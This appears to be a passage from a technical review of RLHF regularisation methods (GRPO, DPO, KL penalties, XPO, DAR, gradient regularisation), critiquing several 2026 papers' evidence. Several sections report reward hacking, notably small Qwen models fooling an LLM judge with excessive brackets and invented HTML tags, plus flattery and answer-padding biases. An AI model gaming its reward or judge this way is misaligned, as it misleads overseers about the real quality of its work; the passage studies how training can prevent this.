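On this dataset, offline DPO reduced diversity sharply, though only from 82.6% to 80.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Online GRPO raised diversity even without the extra reward, which added less than a point. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the extra reward raised the Qwen model's diversity by about two points but cut its accuracy from 69.5% to 66.8%. These results use the same diversity score that the models were trained to raise, so an increase is weak evidence that readers would find the answers more varied.

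GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If every response in a group is wrong, only the diversity scores differ, and the division cancels the weight given to them. Scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whether diversity counts for half of the reward or a hundredth. Wang and colleagues welcome this because without the diversity scores the rewards would be identical, and the model would learn nothing from the group. But it also means that training reinforces the most varied wrong answer just as strongly when diversity has little weight.

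### What the starting model passes on

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between equally rewarded responses, as in the earlier example of two correct bug fixes. The same holds for a correct answer and a wrong one that the scorer accepts. Suppose the reference policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time, the accepted wrong one 10%, and rejected answers the other 60%. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, then with β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives the correct answer 75% of the time and the accepted wrong one 25%. Raising β to 1 lowers these figures to 48% and 16%, but wrong answers still make up a quarter of the accepted ones.

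In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) take this inheritance as a baseline and measure how real training departs from it. They used 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers and a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted one wrong answer as well as the right one. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer and trained the network on the checker's reward alone.

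Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted ones. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, though one collapsed run out of ten raised the average and the median was 11%. At three times the learning rate, the share for that common wrong answer rose by about 60 percentage points, with increases in all ten runs.

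The difference comes from shared parameters. When one problem's checker rejects an answer, the update makes that answer less likely on other problems too, including the few whose checkers accept it. When most checkers accept the answer, sharing makes it more likely across problems. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the effect. This is a toy setting, but a bias toward flattery on every prompt resembles an answer that most checkers accept, the case that training suppresses least.

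### Conservative checkpoints and later hacking

Online training can amplify or suppress a model's existing tendencies, so the offline settings may matter later. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that cautious offline training makes later reward hacking worse. They trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback using DPO with β set to 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each model online on GSM8K maths problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and measured true quality by the share of correct answers.

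Their measure of hacking, the Goodhart gap, compares the growth of the two. Writing $\hat r_t$ for the average reward-model score at step $t$ and $r^*_t$ for accuracy, it is

$$G_t = \frac{\hat r_t}{|\hat r_0| + \varepsilon} - \frac{r^*_t}{|r^*_0| + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They add up the gap over the run, counting only the steps where it is positive. The totals rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

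Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β lowers the model's entropy, making its responses less varied, and that the reward models then disagree more about those responses, which training exploits. Their measurements support only part of this. Disagreement among the reward models rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the three DPO models had nearly identical entropies, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the high-β model's entropy rose slightly during online training. The paper's conclusion says that high β pushes responses away from the reward models' training data, yet the high-β model's responses were closer to those data than the low-β model's. The theoretical support is also weak, because the paper states that entropy falls as β rises but its appendix derives the opposite.

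The measure is unreliable because it depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score changes no preference, but a rise from 0.01 to 0.51 multiplies the first term by 51, while the same rise from 1.01 to 1.51 multiplies it by about 1.5.

The second term can also be misleading. In the low-β run the gap fell to about −3 million. That would happen if the model got no answers right at the first measurement. The formula would then divide later accuracy by ε, about 0.00000012, turning an accuracy of 36% into 3 million. If so, the low-β model's hacking total may be low because, after starting at zero accuracy, almost any correct answer made the gap negative. The gap was mostly negative in the other runs as well. By the formula, this means accuracy grew more relative to its starting value than the reward did, though Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as a sign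 that the reward models overestimate quality.

Changing the offline β also changes the strength of the online penalty in proportion, so the experiment can't attribute the result to the offline stage. The paper reports significance below 0.05, but three totals fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, or about 0.17. Sahoo and colleagues derive a best β of 1.08 from a fitted curve that has three parameters for three points and would closely fit any increasing totals of this kind.

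The claim could still be true, but this study doesn't establish it. Even the lowest β was three times the common setting of 0.1. The study tested no form of caution other than a high β, so it included none of the explicitly pessimistic losses. The evidence on one of these, χPO, is also less certain now, because Çağatan and Akgün say they could not reproduce its published results.

### Exploration and optimism

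A stronger objection to caution, already made against pessimism, is that raters only judge responses the model gives. In online DPO, the model samples two responses, a rater compares them, and the pair joins the training data. If the best response to a prompt has a probability of 0.1%, there is a 67% chance that 200 pairs sampled for that prompt won't include it.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can be a serious obstacle even with two possible responses. For some reference policies, online DPO has a constant chance of staying well short of the optimum for $\tfrac{1}{2} e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. At β = 0.05 that is only 6 rounds, but at β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. The problem therefore arises when the penalty is weak enough to permit a large change in behaviour but training never produces the data that would prompt one.

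Their method, XPO, pairs each response from the current model with a response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy, and adds a bonus to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}} = -\sum \log \sigma(\beta m) + \alpha \sum \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)$$

Training lowers this loss partly by making the reference policy's usual responses less likely, which moves probability to responses the reference policy rarely gives. The added term is Liu and colleagues' pessimistic supervised regulariser with its sign reversed, so it favours unfamiliar responses on the basis that they might be good.

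Optimism makes sense online because a rater can correct it. If the model tries an unfamiliar response and the rater dislikes it, that comparison joins the training data and teaches the model to avoid the response. Offline training can't make this correction because it collects no new comparisons. Xie and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about exploration, XPO approaches the best policy even if the initial model hardly covers it. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

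Like the guarantees for pessimistic losses, this guarantee assumes that the labels have no systematic bias. If a flawed reward model supplies the labels, a model that searches more widely will find the flaws sooner, and the labels will favour responses that exploit them. Exploration therefore requires a more accurate reward model, whereas a KL penalty reduces the accuracy needed by keeping the trained model close to the reference model.

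### Two reference points in one penalty

Online training usually limits the model in two ways. A KL penalty ties it to the initial policy $\pi_0$, and a cap on each update keeps it close to the current policy $\pi_t$. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that as the two policies move apart, few policies remain close to both. They replace the two limits with one objective:

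$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)] - \beta\Big(\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha) D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\Big)$$

The advantage $A$ is a response's reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. Adding the two penalties together is equivalent to a single KL penalty towards a blend of both policies, and the best next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

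Dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR) approaches this policy by supervised learning. It samples responses from the current model and trains on each with the weight $(\pi_0/\pi_t)^{\alpha}\, e^{A/\beta}$, capped at 20.

Repeating the exact update forever would bring the policy to a fixed point, where $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$. That point is $\pi \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$, which is also the optimum under an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient $\alpha\beta$. The main experiments use α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, so the equivalent coefficient is 0.005. Any advantage of DAR must therefore come from the path the updates take to the fixed point or from the weak overall penalty. With α = 0 the update has no such fixed point, and the model can drift without limit.

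At these settings, the pull towards the initial policy is very weak. DAR scales advantages to a standard deviation of 1, so a response one standard deviation above average has an advantage weight of $e^{20}$. Because of the cap, the initial policy has no effect on this response unless its log-probability is about 170 lower under $\pi_0$ than under $\pi_t$.

He et al. trained Qwen2-7B on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scoring the responses. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DAR's responses beat the supervised model's 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 83.6% for online DPO. Most of DAR's lead over GRPO came from summarisation, and the two were level on harmlessness. In a separate test on HelpSteer2 prompts, DAR's length-corrected win rate over its initial model was 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 52.3% for RLOO.

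They also plot reward against KL divergence, but for DAR they use the blended divergence. When the model has barely moved since the last update, the blended divergence is about α times the divergence from the initial policy, so with α = 0.1 the plot can understate DAR's drift tenfold. The plot therefore doesn't show that DAR earns more reward at the same distance from the initial policy.

He et al. present DAR as a remedy for reward hacking, but they observed hacking directly in only one experiment. As they lowered α, both performance and response length increased. At α = 0, responses became needlessly long, and 8% lacked an end-of-sequence token. This is good evidence that some regularisation towards the initial policy is necessary, but it doesn't show that DAR's blended regularisation prevents hacking better than an ordinary KL penalty.

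### Looking for flat regions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer the model away from sharp peaks in the reward without limiting how far it moves. Suppose two answers mean almost the same thing, but one contains odd brackets and scores four points higher. If true quality changes gradually, the reward model must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a sharp peak is therefore more likely to be exploiting an error.

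To find flatter regions, they penalise the squared length of the gradient of the expected reward $J$ with respect to the model's parameters φ:

$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, sharp or flat, but noise in training keeps moving the model off the top. If one peak has ten times the curvature of another, the same small displacement gives a gradient ten times as long and a penalty 100 times as large. To apply the penalty, the training code computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses and uses the difference. In one experiment this added 0.09 seconds to a training step in which generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

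The formal argument assumes a continuous action space and a Gaussian policy, neither of which describes text, so the evidence for the method is experimental. Some of the experiments test reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. In theory, $k$ resets have the same optimum as dividing β by $k$. But on TL;DR, with a separate gold reward model as the judge, resets scored better than any fixed β. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they raised GRPO's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient, the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error all shrank late in each cycle, which suggests that resets help by letting training settle in flatter regions.

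Resets hardly changed the results of DPO, however. The same Pythia model's win rate was 45.5% with the method of Gorbatovski and colleagues and 45.9% with ordinary DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks a flatter solution could avoid. If they are right, the benefits of gradient regularisation may not carry over to DPO-style losses.

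Their test of reward hacking is the most direct of those on online penalties here. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a regulariser, the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's score rose steeply while true accuracy peaked early, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with results for an exact answer check in place of the judge's score for comparison:

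| Reward for correctness | Regulariser | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge | None | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge | KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge | Gradient | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Exact check | None | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Exact check | KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Exact check | Gradient | 56.2 | 75.7 |

This experiment has an identified exploit and a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge. Gradient regularisation prevented the worst of the damage, though both models still did better with the exact check and no regulariser. The comparison with the KL penalty is less reliable, because Ackermann and colleagues took the penalty's strength from earlier experiments instead of tuning it for this task, and searched over learning rates only for the gradient method and the unregularised one.

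In a separate experiment, each regulariser was tuned for chat instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano both supplying the preferences and judging the results. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference responses was 59.2% with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. With smaller models, gradient regularisation led the KL penalty by about 1.6 points. Because the same model filled both roles, these scores can't show whether the trained models exploited its biases.

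Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong. They saw no such case, but some familiar biases don't produce sharp peaks. For example, a reward model that adds 0.01 for every extra token gives similar bonuses to answers of similar length, so the argument from sharp peaks gives no reason to expect gradient regularisation to stop a model from padding its answers.
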